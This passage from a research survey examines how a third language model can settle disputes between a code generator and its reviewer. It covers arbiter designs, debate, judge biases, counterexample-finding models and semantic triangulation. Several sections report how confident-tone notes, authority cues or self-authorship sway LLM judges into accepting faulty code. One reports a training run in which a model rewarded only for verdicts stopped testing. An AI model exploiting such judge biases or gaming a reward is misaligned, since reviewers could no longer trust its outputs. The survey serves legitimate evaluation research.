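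By Xiang and colleagues' counts, either cross-model pairing would solve 109 of the 116 problems (94.0%) if an arbiter always chose correctly between the draft and the reviewer's version. For Claude's drafts reviewed by GPT-5.5, that is 11.2 percentage points more than accepting every revision, but only 2.6 more than keeping every draft.

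## Settling a dispute between generator and reviewer with a third model

An arbiter is worth adding only if it settles disputes better than a fixed rule would, such as always keeping the draft or always accepting the revision. Xiang and colleagues' experiment suggests that this is hard. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's drafts, the choice between draft and revision changed the result on only 16 problems, and always keeping the draft was right on 13 of them (81%). When Claude reviewed GPT-5.5's drafts, always accepting the revision was right on 26 of 31 such problems (84%).

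An arbiter would have to be right about disputes more often than the better coding model to improve on simply trusting that model. It is more useful when the two models are about equally good at coding, or when nobody knows which is better.

### Four designs

| Design | What the third model reads | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Blind arbiter | The request and the program | Its own verdict, which breaks the tie |
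| Informed arbiter | The request, the program, the objection and the defence | A ruling for one side, or sometimes a compromise |
| Meta-reviewer | The request, the program and several independent reviews | One decision, with instructions for any revision |
| Critic | The request, the program and one review | Challenges to the review, before the generator acts on it |

In the median dispute, a blind arbiter would judge the generator's program without being told of any objection, which gives the same result as a three-way vote. An informed arbiter would also read both sides' arguments. These could lead it to check even-length lists, which it might otherwise miss, but they could also lead it to accept a false claim.

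A meta-reviewer and a critic both work on reviews, and in their usual form neither receives a defence from the generator. They reduce the number of bad objections that reach the generator, but they don't settle a dispute in which the generator has refused to change its code.

### Two informed arbiters

*TriAdReview* (Zhou, Dai and Ling, 2026) describes a system with an informed arbiter for writing technical documents, including code. The generator, DeepSeek v4 Pro, writes a proposal. Two reviewers read its first 3,000 characters and suggest changes. One, agnes-2.0-flash, looks for over-engineering, and the other, mimo-v2.5-pro, looks for crashes, data loss and security gaps. The generator accepts or rejects each suggestion. If it rejects one, the arbiter rules for the generator, the reviewer or a compromise, and the generator has to follow the ruling in its next version.

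The role of judge rotates so that no reviewer rules on its own suggestion. Mimo judges the suggestions from agnes that the generator rejected. But DeepSeek, the generator, judges the rejected suggestions from mimo, so it rules on its own disputes with that reviewer. Across 212 disputes, 58.0% of the rulings favored the generator, 26.9% were compromises and 15.1% favored the reviewer. Zhou and colleagues don't break these figures down by judge, so it isn't clear how much the generator's success depended on its own rulings.

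Compromise works better for a design document than for a disputed output. If one model gives 5 as the median of [1, 3, 5, 7] and the other gives 4, the midpoint, 4.5, is wrong under every convention for computing a median.

The experiment provides little evidence about code correctness because nobody ran the programs. Two models scored the documents for completeness, technical depth, feasibility, novelty and clarity. By DeepSeek's scores, the full system raised the average from 23.8 to 26.2 out of 50, with a gain of 20.8% on the code task. By mimo's scores, the overall gain was only 2.7% and not statistically significant. Both scorers had also helped produce the documents. The full system added a second reviewer and a second round of revision along with the judge, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of arbitration. The full system cost seven times as much as the generator alone.

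Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, took more care to keep their arbiter impartial. They wanted to know why coding agents submit faulty engineering simulations after running their own checks. Three models (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7) independently labeled 249 failed attempts with up to six types of testing failure, such as checking too few cases. In 104 cases, all three chose exactly the same labels. The other 145 went to GPT-6 Astra, which read the original evidence and each model's labels and reasons. The researchers replaced the three models' names with anonymous identifiers and told Astra not to count votes.

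Astra could also choose a label that none of the judges had proposed. This allows an arbiter to correct a mistake that all the judges share, but only in a case where they disagree about something else. Astra could not correct any shared mistakes in the 104 unanimous cases because it did not receive them.

The study doesn't measure how often Astra was right, because there is no answer key for the labels. Hamdi and colleagues acknowledge that some labels may be wrong. The researchers had already run all 249 programs and found that they failed, so Astra didn't decide whether any program was correct.

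### Merging several reviews

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MARS*, proposed the meta-reviewer as a cheaper alternative to group debate, in which every model reads and answers all the others. Their Multi-Agent Review System resembles peer review at a journal:

1. An author model writes an answer and shows its reasoning.
2. Several reviewers, working separately, each accept or reject the answer, state their confidence and explain any errors.
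3. A meta-reviewer reads the answer and all the reviews, then accepts or rejects the answer. If it rejects the answer, it gives the author a single set of corrections.
4. The author revises, and the review starts again, up to a fixed number of rounds.

In one example, the author model correctly calculated that one dog weighed 22 times as much as another, but then used the wrong weight for the smaller dog. One reviewer identified the mistake, while a second rejected the answer without saying where it went wrong. A vote would also have rejected the answer, but the meta-reviewer told the author to recalculate from the correct weight, and the author then got the right result.

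Wang and colleagues tested MARS on exam questions and school mathematics, not on code. MARS was about as accurate as debate and used roughly half as many tokens. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o-mini scored 48.3% with MARS, using 7,903 tokens per question, and 47.5% with debate, using 17,083.

The paper also varies which model plays each role, using GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mixtral 8x22b. Four of the comparisons change only the meta-reviewer. In three of these, accuracy on GPQA was 2.7 to 4.7 percentage points higher when the meta-reviewer and author were different models, and in the fourth it was 1.3 points lower. The paper's description implies about 300 answers per score, so even the largest difference is about 1.2 standard errors. The results are compatible with either a benefit from using a different model as arbiter or no effect.

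A meta-reviewer can also overturn a correct answer. When the researchers gave the reviewers contrasting personas, such as conservative and aggressive, accuracy on GPQA fell by 1.3 to 4.0 points for all five models tested. They found that aggressive reviewers often criticized correct answers, which could lead the meta-reviewer to order unnecessary changes.

### A critic for the reviewer

Qiu and Gill adapted MARS to code and compared it with their own reviewer–critic loop, called Adversarial Review. The reviewer lists the bugs it sees, and a critic in a fresh session checks whether each one is real and whether the reviewer missed any. If the critic disagrees, the reviewer revises its review, and the exchange can continue for up to five rounds. The generator edits the code only after the two agree, and then a new review begins. The process ends when the reviewer and critic agree on the first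 pass that the program has no flaws.

This version of MARS uses three reviewers and at most two rounds of revision. Its instructions tell the meta-reviewer to weigh evidence instead of counting votes, and warn that a reviewer can be confidently wrong.

| Method | Model roles | LiveCodeBench, 105 tasks | Hard tasks solved, of 57 | SWE-bench Verified | Review quality (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
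| Generator alone | 1 | 77% | 35 | 71.6% | – |
| Generator reviews its own code | 1 | 77% | 35 | – | – |
| One reviewer | 2 | 77% | 36 | – | 0.495 |
| Two reviewers | 3 | 75% | 34 | – | 0.503 |
| MARS | 5 | 82% | 39 | 72.6% | 0.501 |
| Reviewer and critic | 3 | 87% | 43 | 75.2% | 0.457 |
| Reviewer and critic, citing code | 3 | – | – | – | 0.533 |

(The paper's text also gives MARS a score of 85% on LiveCodeBench, but the 5-point gaps it reports on either side of MARS fit the 82% in its table.)

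Adding one or two reviewers without a critic or meta-reviewer did not improve results. The loop with a critic solved ten more LiveCodeBench tasks than the generator alone, eight of them hard. The generator had already solved 46 of the 48 easier tasks.

These differences are small relative to the number of tasks. If the runs were independent, the loop's gain over the generator alone would be about 1.9 standard errors on LiveCodeBench and 1.3 on SWE-bench Verified, both below the usual threshold of two. Its lead over MARS is about one standard error on each benchmark. MARS solved only five more SWE-bench tasks than the generator did alone.

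Each method attempted the same tasks, so treating the runs as independent probably understates the evidence. The proper calculation requires the number of tasks the loop fixed and the number it broke, neither of which Qiu and Gill report. A net gain of 18 SWE-bench tasks would be 2.8 standard errors if the loop fixed 30 and broke 12, but only 1.8 if it fixed 60 and broke 42.

The gain may also have come from extra revisions rather than from the critic. With one or two reviewers, the generator edited its program only once, and with MARS at most twice, while the critic's loop kept returning the program for edits until a review found nothing wrong. A single reviewer with the same number of revisions might have done as well. The researchers also developed the loop step by step on LiveCodeBench, which makes its high score there less surprising and SWE-bench Verified the fairer test.

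These experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5 in every role, so they compare ways of organizing sessions of one model and provide no evidence about using a different model to settle a dispute.

Two SWE-bench cases show the critic's effect most clearly. In one, clearing a chart in Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, also reset the settings for the chart's axis labels, so labels the user had hidden reappeared. Working alone, the generator wrote a 45-line patch that restored the settings after the reset. MARS produced a similar 50-line patch, and both failed the hidden tests. In the critic's loop, the reviewer made the same mistake at first, but the critic caught it. The final patch, about 20 lines long, removed the overly broad reset and passed.

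The other is the table-writing task described earlier, in which the critic let through a concern that went beyond the task. Qiu and Gill suggest that a future version could include a critic that checks whether each proposed change belongs to the task.

### False consensus

Qiu and Gill say the loop scored low on reviewing 100 real code changes because of false consensus, which is agreement based on pressure to agree rather than on evidence.

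In one case, the reviewer approved a change containing a bug that the researchers later confirmed by hand. The critic pointed out the bug, but conceded after the reviewer replied with a confident argument that cited no code. The final review did not report the bug. The loop's F1 score on this change was 0.286, while MARS, whose reviewers do not exchange messages, caught the bug and scored 0.667.

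A critic that agrees too readily can also let false objections through. In another case, the reviewer found one real bug and added two or three tentative concerns. The critic endorsed all of them and added another speculative bug. The model that scored the reviews classified three of the five comments as fabricated.

The researchers then changed the instructions. A critic that disagreed had to either cite code that contradicted the reviewer's point or state that it had a concern without such evidence. The reviewer had to answer an unsupported concern by citing code that either confirmed or refuted the bug. With these instructions, the loop's average F1 rose from 0.457 to 0.533, the highest of any method.

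Requiring citations may not explain the whole improvement. The new instructions also told the reviewer to include any missed bug that the critic named, which by itself should have kept the real bug in the first case, and to keep all its findings once the critic agreed. Qiu and Gill wrote these rules after studying failures on the same 100 code changes and didn't test them on new ones. They also didn't use the rules in the LiveCodeBench or SWE-bench experiments, so it is still unknown whether the rules lead to more correct programs.

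### Letting both sides argue

In a debate, the generator and a critic argue before an arbiter, which then rules on the program. This design is the closest to the dispute over the median function. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests it in one of the few experiments where a different third model rules on code with known answers.

A generator writes a program for a competition problem. A second session of the same model, acting as critic, labels the program correct or incorrect. Each side then argues for its position over two rounds, without seeing the other's argument for the current round. A smaller model reads the exchange and judges whether the program is correct. In the comparison condition, the generator defends its program with no critic.

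The researchers scored the arbiter's verdicts by macro-F1, which averages its F1 scores on correct and incorrect programs, so an arbiter can't do well by accepting everything. On 976 problems, adding the critic changed the score as follows:

| Generator and critic | Arbiter | Change in macro-F1, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 (−1.6 with a simpler prompt) |
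| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |

Only the gains in the first row are statistically significant. Debate also helped two other groups of models on logic puzzles. In all three successful groups, the arbiter accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers and rejected about as many correct ones as before.

Elasky and colleagues find that in the three groups where debate helped, the critic was better than the arbiter at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and the arbiter checked the critic's claims for itself. In the other two groups, the critic was no better than the arbiter and seemed to make it check less. In a sample of correct verdicts, the smaller gpt-oss model worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. It tended to summarize the critic's opinion instead. With only five groups, the researchers treat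 this explanation as a hypothesis.

Where debate helped, the arbiter's score was within three points of the reviewer's. A developer could have followed the reviewer's verdict without an arbiter and done about as well. The gain therefore came from having a good reviewer, whose judgment the arbiter mostly passed on.

The later arguments also made little difference. In the successful groups, arbiters given only the opening statements reached the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases, so one objection and one ruling may be enough. Earlier experiments found clearer gains from debate when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see. An arbiter in a code dispute can usually read the whole program, so the arguments can only direct its attention to material it already has.

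The experiment measured the accuracy of the arbiter's verdicts, not the correctness of the final code, because no model revised the program after the ruling. It also did not test an arbiter from another developer or one as strong as the generator. The arbiter was always weaker because the experiment was designed to test whether weak models can supervise strong ones. A direct test would give the same disputes to a strong model from another developer, apply its rulings and run the resulting programs. It would then compare the results with those from always keeping the draft and from always accepting the revision.

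Some disputes have no correct ruling because the task's description doesn't match its tests. Elasky and colleagues found such tasks while running debates on another benchmark, BigCodeBench. An arbiter can still choose a side, but only a person who knows what the task should require can correct the description.

### What sways an arbiter

An informed arbiter may respond to the way a side presents its case as well as to the code. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, measured this by asking models which of two programs was better, when one was correct and the other was not. They then added a short note to the prompt describing each side, and left the code unchanged. The note always concerned the same position, so it favored the correct program in half the tests and the incorrect one in the other half. The table shows how often two small judges chose the correct program:

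| Note about the first program | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, first is correct | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, second is correct | Qwen3-4B, first is correct | Qwen3-4B, second is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | 44.3% | 67.5% | 75.4% |
| Confident tone | 92.6% | 8.4% | 76.4% | 66.9% |
| Refined version of the other | 86.9% | 16.8% | 76.7% | 65.5% |
| Follows an expert handbook | 78.1% | 23.9% | 71.7% | 71.7% |
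| From the judge's own model family | 63.5% | 46.2% | 67.4% | 73.9% |

With the confident-tone note, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B chose the first program about 92% of the time, whether or not it was correct. But this model was barely better than a coin toss without any note, averaging 53% over the two orders. Qwen3-4B averaged 71%, and the same note shifted its choices by only about nine points. A judge that can tell which program works seems to depend less on such cues. (Qwen3-4B also failed to give a verdict in the required format more than half the time.)

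Developers would normally use a much larger model as an arbiter. Zhao and colleagues also tested a GPT-based judge, which was more accurate, but a note about formatting and trivia still lowered its accuracy on unit tests from 77.5% to 62.5%.

Each small judge also favored one position when there was no note. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B did better when the correct program came first, and Qwen3-4B did better when it came second. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) tested how well models predict which code developers prefer. It reports accuracy gaps due to order of 8% to 24% in general-purpose models and 10% to 45% in models trained as judges.

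The order in which a judge reads the arguments can matter as much as the order in which it reads the programs. In debates that did not involve code, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that the accuracy of one group of judges using Google's Gemma model rose from 77.0% to 94.8% with the arguments in one order, but fell to 29.3% with the order reversed. Gemma's stated confidence stayed above 93% in every condition, so a developer couldn't have used it to detect the wrong rulings.

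A simple precaution is to ask the third model for each ruling twice, with the two sides in opposite orders, and to treat the dispute as unresolved if the rulings differ. This doubles the number of arbitration calls and removes only the effect of position, so a confidently worded argument can still sway the ruling.

Arbiters may also favor their own code. *Coding Triangle* (2025) found that DeepSeek-V3 was more inclined to judge its own solutions correct than those of QwQ-32B. Hiding authorship helps in some settings. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models rated sets of story constraints. They showed no preference for their own work when it was unlabeled, but gave higher scores to anything labeled as theirs, whoever had written it.

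Hiding who wrote a piece of code may not stop a model from favoring its own. The label for the judge's own model family had little effect in Zhao and colleagues' experiment. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, the GPT reviewers were more lenient toward their own code even though nobody had told them who wrote it. They may recognize their own style or find their own way of solving a problem convincing. An arbiter that is neither the generator nor the reviewer avoids the most direct form of this bias, though a related model could share it.

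The program itself can also contain misleading claims. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) added cues such as appeals to authority and statements that the code was correct, without changing what the programs did. In all five programming languages tested, these cues could lead judges to accept code they had previously rejected as wrong. Every judge was susceptible, and the countermeasures the researchers tried did not solve the problem.

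Even without such cues, judges that only read code can miss many faults. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, the best of eight older models, GPT-4-turbo, accepted half of the incorrect programs. Current models are better, but disputed programs are probably harder than average. Requiring each side to cite code gives the arbiter something specific to check, but this helps only if the arbiter checks it. The smaller gpt-oss model usually failed to do so once a critic had offered an opinion.

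## Deciding by a failing input instead of an opinion

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*, describe a program that passed every official test for a problem in the USA Computing Olympiad (USACO), a programming contest, but was still wrong. The problem asks for a list of numbers in which certain stretches have a given minimum or maximum. The program uses 0 to mean that a position has no minimum set, but the problem also allows 0 as a minimum. Asked for a list of one number with a minimum of 0, the program reports that no such list exists, although [0] is one.

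A failing input, or counterexample, is a valid input on which a program demonstrably gives the wrong result. One is enough to show that the program is incorrect, no matter how many tests it has passed or how many reviewers have approved it. How reliable a vote is depends on how accurate and independent the voters are, and a confident tone can sway an arbiter that rules on arguments. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the program on it, without having to trust the model that found it.

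Failing to find a counterexample doesn't show that a program is correct. In another USACO case, a model ran an officially accepted program on 2,000 random inputs and found no wrong answer. The model then found a loop that takes n² steps, where n is the size of the largest group of identical cows. With 200,000 identical cows, which the problem allows, the loop takes 40 billion steps and the program runs out of time.

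An input on which two programs differ is also weaker evidence than a counterexample. If one median function returns 3 for [1, 3] and another returns 2, at least one is wrong under any single convention, but you can't tell which by running them unless you know the correct output.

### How ARBITER works

The model that broke both USACO programs is ARBITER, which has 35 billion parameters and checks one program at a time. It reads the problem and the program and can run its own code. It can't see the official tests, a reference solution or the result of checking its own counterexample. Each review ends with three outputs:

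- a verdict, which is either acceptance or one of five types of failure, such as a wrong answer or a timeout
- a diagnosis in ordinary language
- a short Python script that prints one input meant to break the program (left empty if the verdict is acceptance or a compile error)

A script can produce inputs too long to write out. One four-line script, for example, generates 200,000 identical cows. A separate judging system runs the script, checks that the input obeys the problem's rules, and runs both the program and a reference solution on it. The counterexample succeeds only if the input is legal and the program fails on it.

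Deng and colleagues built ARBITER from the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's better attempts. They used 20,000 programs written for 6,145 contest problems. Of these, 85% were incorrect, and nearly half of the incorrect programs scored 76 to 99 out of 100, so many of the bugs were probably subtle.

In one training run, the researchers rewarded the model only for correct verdicts. The reward rose, but accuracy on a separate set of programs stayed between 56% and 58%. The model's average tool use fell from 4.9 calls per review to less than one. Testing could add little reward, since rejecting every program would earn 85% of the maximum.

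The final reward depends mostly on evidence:

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| The model correctly rejects a program | 0.05 |
| Its script also runs | +0.05 |
| The script prints a legal input | +0.10 |
| The program fails on that input | +0.75 |
| The model also names the right type of failure | +0.05 |
| The model correctly accepts a program | 1.00 |

Under this scheme, rejecting every program without a script would earn an average reward of about 0.04, and accepting every program would earn 0.15. A correct acceptance gets the full reward without any evidence because no single input can prove a program correct. The model gets an extra 0.10 for a valid counterexample to a program that the official tests accept. The reward doesn't depend on whether the diagnosis is accurate.

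The researchers also tried subtracting 0.5 each time the model accepted an incorrect program, which made it more cautious. On harder problems, 81.0% of the programs it accepted were correct, up from 77.8%, but it accepted 62.9% of the correct programs, down from 76.7%. They left this penalty out of the final version.

### How often the counterexamples work

Deng and colleagues tested ARBITER on two benchmarks. USACO-Judge, which they built, has 900 programs written by five language models and five human programmers to solve 39 problems from 2026. One third of the programs are correct. UOJ-Bench has 1,525 faulty programs, of which 1,046 had passed the standard tests before someone found inputs that made them fail.

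After training, the model found a failing input for 62.67% of faulty programs across both benchmarks, up from 40.61%. On USACO-Judge, training raised the accuracy of accept-or-reject verdicts from 71.41% to 87.41%. Rejecting every program would have been right 66.7% of the time, so the starting accuracy was only about 5 points higher than that.

The table compares ARBITER with other models. The fourth column, calculated from the paper's figures, shows how accurate the verdicts on USACO-Judge would be if a rejection counted only when its counterexample worked.

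| Model | Faulty programs broken | Correct verdicts | Correct if only working counterexamples count | Output cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B, without tools | 16.1% | 65.1% | 50% | $0.001 |
| Qwen3.6-35B, with tools | 40.6% | 71.4% | 71% | $0.006 |
| ARBITER, with tools | 62.7% | 87.4% | 90% | $0.005 |
| GLM-5.2, without tools | 66.3% | 84.7% | 88% | $0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, without tools | 75.7% | 86.1% | 93% | $1.13 |
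| GPT-5.5, without tools | 81.5% | 91.9% | 94% | $0.29 |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 found more counterexamples by reasoning alone than ARBITER did by running code. They would probably do even better with tools, but the experiment didn't test this. Both models also have successors now. ARBITER's main advantage is that it costs about one sixty-fifth as much as GPT-5.5.

Checking the counterexamples helps most with Claude Opus 4.8, which rejected about a third of the correct programs on the harder USACO problems. A correct program has no working counterexample, so a developer with the judging system could have dismissed all of those rejections. Dismissing every rejection that lacks a working counterexample would work badly with a model that is bad at finding them, because it would let through most of the faulty programs.

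The rule also lets through subtle faults. Of the UOJ-Bench programs that had passed the standard tests, ARBITER rejected 83.4% but produced a working counterexample for only 50.7%. A developer who ignored every objection without a counterexample would accept about half of these programs. GPT-5.5 produced working counterexamples for 77.0% of the same programs.

A working counterexample proves that a program is wrong, but the explanation given with it can still be mistaken. Three competitive programmers checked 400 of ARBITER's diagnoses and found 83% correct. Of the 65 incorrect ones, 37 described a bug in a program that had full marks, without a valid counterexample. Among diagnoses that came with a counterexample, the counterexample worked for 71.6% of the correct diagnoses and 10.3% of the incorrect or vague ones.

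### Choosing and repairing programs

ARBITER can also choose among candidate programs. In this experiment, two Qwen3 models each wrote 64 programs per problem for LiveCodeBench and OJBench, another set of contest problems. ARBITER reviewed each program one or eight times, and the researchers picked at random from those with the most acceptances. The figures are percentages of problems solved:

| How the program is chosen | Qwen3-30B, LiveCodeBench | Qwen3-30B, OJBench | Qwen3-235B, LiveCodeBench | Qwen3-235B, OJBench |
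|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 66.2 | 28.9 | 74.7 | 37.1 |
| Voting on outputs (better of two versions) | 70.0 | 32.4 | 78.5 | 41.4 |
| CodeT | 70.5 | 32.1 | 79.2 | 40.6 |
| Agentic Verifier, the best earlier method | 73.7 | 34.9 | 82.9 | 48.6 |
| ARBITER, one review each | 82.6 | 43.6 | 87.7 | 53.3 |
| ARBITER, eight reviews each | 84.6 | 46.3 | 89.3 | 56.1 |
| Selection ceiling | 86.3 | 50.0 | 92.6 | 62.1 |

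With the smaller Qwen3 model on LiveCodeBench, a single review of each program gained 16.4 of the 20.1 points available. The comparison isn't exact, because the first four rows come from an earlier study that used different programs from the same models. It also doesn't hold computation equal across methods. At half a cent per review, reviewing 64 programs costs about $0.30 per problem for one review each and about $2.30 for eight.

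Nobody checked the counterexamples in this experiment. The selection relied on ARBITER's verdicts, so it was still a vote of opinions, although ARBITER had tested the programs. Its verdicts were unusually accurate. It accepted only 3.6% of the smaller model's incorrect programs and 6.3% of the larger model's, and about 88% of the correct programs from both. This supports having a reviewer run code even when no reference solution is available to confirm its findings.

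ARBITER's diagnoses were more useful than its counterexample scripts for repairing programs. On the 12 hardest USACO problems, GPT-OSS-120B revised its programs up to eight times and then submitted one version. It averaged 21.8 points out of 100 when given only its previous code, 26.3 when also given ARBITER's verdict and script, and 32.8 when given the verdict and diagnosis instead. The diagnosis did better than the script in 10 of 12 such comparisons, and providing both did not consistently improve scores further. The model revising the code received the script's code but not the failing program's output or the correct answer, which may have made the script harder to use.

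The researchers also tried this kind of repair on the six problems of the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for secondary-school students. The contest allows 50 submissions per problem and returns a score for each. GPT-OSS-120B's expected total rose from 240.49 points out of 600 to 385.46 after four rounds of revision with ARBITER's feedback, which is above the gold-medal threshold of 361.12. With the official judge's feedback instead, the expected total was 334.6.

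This comparison limits submissions but not computation. ARBITER's reviews didn't use any submissions, so GPT-OSS-120B could start with 50 drafts for each program. With the official judge, every round of feedback used a submission, which limited the model to ten starting drafts per problem. Some of the 51-point difference may come from the larger number of drafts. Private reviews are still useful when official feedback is scarce, because they allow more drafts.

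### Tasks with several valid outputs

Some tasks accept more than one output for the same input. Dai, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation*, cite an estimate that about 30% of programming-contest problems have no unique correct output. On these problems, two correct programs can produce different outputs, so a difference doesn't show that either is wrong. Majority voting can also favor a wrong answer, because the correct programs' votes are split among different outputs while programs that share a mistake may all produce the same one.

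In one of their examples, the program receives a word and a pattern of letters and question marks. It must replace each question mark with a letter so that the word's letters appear in order in the result, though not necessarily next to each other. The pattern "a?" has 26 valid results for the word "a" but only one, "ab", for the word "ab".

GPT-4o's most common mistake on this task was to replace each question mark with the next unused letter of the word without first crossing off letters already in the pattern. Given "a?" and "ab", such a program tries "aa" and wrongly reports that the task is impossible. This behavior had a probability of 0.23, compared with 0.14 for all the correct programs combined. A vote would therefore favor the mistake even if all the correct programs were counted as equivalent.

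Semantic triangulation has the model solve related problems that need different algorithms, then checks whether the solutions fit together. In this example there are three steps:

1. The model writes programs that list every valid result for a given pattern and word. It also writes programs for the reverse problem, which take a pattern and a finished result and list every word that would allow that result.
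2. The system keeps a listing program only if it matches a reverse program in both directions. For the pattern "a?" and the result "ab", the reverse program should return "a", "b" and "ab". The listing program must then include "ab" among the valid results for each of these words.
3. The system runs the original candidates and discards any whose output isn't on the list.

A listing program with the common mistake would find no result for the word "ab", but a correct reverse program would include that word, so the two would disagree. For the faulty listing program to pass the check, the reverse program would need a corresponding mistake, despite working differently. In the experiment, the procedure rejected the common mistake and selected a correct program whose behavior had a probability of only 0.07.

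Dai and colleagues explain the advantage with a formula. Let $\pi_i$ be the probability that a program for the original problem shows behavior i, and $\pi'_i$ the probability that a program for the transformed problem shows the matching behavior. If c is the correct behavior, the probability that a matching pair is correct is

$$\frac{\pi_c\,\pi'_c}{\sum_i \pi_i\,\pi'_i}$$

Comparing two programs for the same problem is the special case in which $\pi'_i = \pi_i$. Suppose 30% of programs are correct, 60% make mistake A and 10% make mistake B. Two programs that agree are then correct 20% of the time, because most agreements come from mistake A. Now suppose the model also solves the transformed problem correctly 30% of the time, but makes the counterpart of A 10% of the time and the counterpart of B 60% of the time. A matching pair is then correct 43% of the time.

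The transformed problem must not be much harder than the original. If only 5% of solutions to the transformed problem were correct, and the counterparts of A and B had probabilities of 15% and 80%, a matching pair would be correct 8% of the time. The transformation must also change the algorithm, because when the researchers only translated problems into Chinese or made a trivial off-by-one change, the models tended to repeat their mistakes and reliability barely improved.

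### How much triangulation helps

Dai and colleagues tested triangulation with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, using 30 programs per task. Triangulation withholds an answer when no solutions match. They compared it with a majority rule, which returns a program only if at least half of the sample behaves the same way. On 175 LiveCodeBench problems, the programs that triangulation returned were correct 7.5 percentage points more often (95% interval 2.5 to 12.6). With GPT-4o, it also found correct programs for five problems on which the majority rule returned nothing.

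Triangulation withheld an answer more often than the majority rule did. It did so about as often as the sample contained no correct program, which other figures in the paper imply was roughly 45% of tasks across both benchmarks. When the sample did contain a correct program, a single wrong behavior was more common than any correct one only 12% of the time. On these benchmarks, then, recognizing when to withhold an answer matters more than choosing a correct program over a wrong majority.

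Withholding more answers can also lower overall performance. Dai and colleagues ran 50 tasks three more times and counted both correct programs and justified refusals as successes. With GPT-4o, triangulation succeeded 65.9% of the time and the majority rule 62.4%, but with Gemini 2.5 Flash, triangulation succeeded 69.6% of the time and the majority rule 73.1%. A user who would rather have no program than a wrong one might still prefer triangulation.

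In about two thirds of its failures, it withheld an answer although a correct program was available, usually because the model couldn't solve the transformed problem. In other cases the transformation lost part of the task, as when "the maximum value at any time" became "the maximum value", which the model took to mean the value at the end. Another 17% were wrong answers caused by shared mistakes, often because the model solved the reverse problem by calling its own solution to the original.

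Triangulation used 4.9 times as many tokens as a simple vote and took 2.5 times as long. It also doesn't suit every task. Functions that answer yes or no are hard to reverse because many inputs can lead to each answer. The method for tasks with several valid outputs was also difficult to apply, and with GPT-4o it produced only 16 usable transformations. Dai and colleagues tested only self-contained functions, and software that stores information and interacts with users would need a different kind of check.

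### When there is no reference answer

The system that judges ARBITER's counterexamples depends on information that programming contests provide and most software projects lack. USACO publishes a reference solution for every problem. Deng and colleagues had experienced programmers write a check for legal inputs for each of the 39 problems, and six problems with several valid outputs needed their own output checkers.

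Without a reference, a failing input may not settle a dispute. In the median example, both sides can agree that the program returns 3 for [1, 3] and still disagree about whether it should. An arbiter has to work out the expected output from the same request, so it may misread the request in the same way the generator did. If it writes its own solution to compare with the program, that solution can contain the same mistake, and testing more inputs would not expose it.

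Triangulation has the same weakness. Dai and colleagues assume that a task may allow several outputs but has no unintended interpretations. A model that misreads the task can carry the misreading into the transformed problem, and the matching solutions will seem to confirm it. A reference solution can also be wrong, as HumanEval's base-conversion solution is when the input is 0.

Crashes and timeouts can be detected without a reference answer, and so can violations of a general rule, such as a sorting function losing an element. Even then, someone has to decide whether the input is legal, for example whether a median function should accept an empty list.

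Even without a reference, a disputed input is useful because the user can say what the output should be without reading any code. In the median example, the arbiter could stop and ask the user whether the median of [1, 3] should be 2 or 3.
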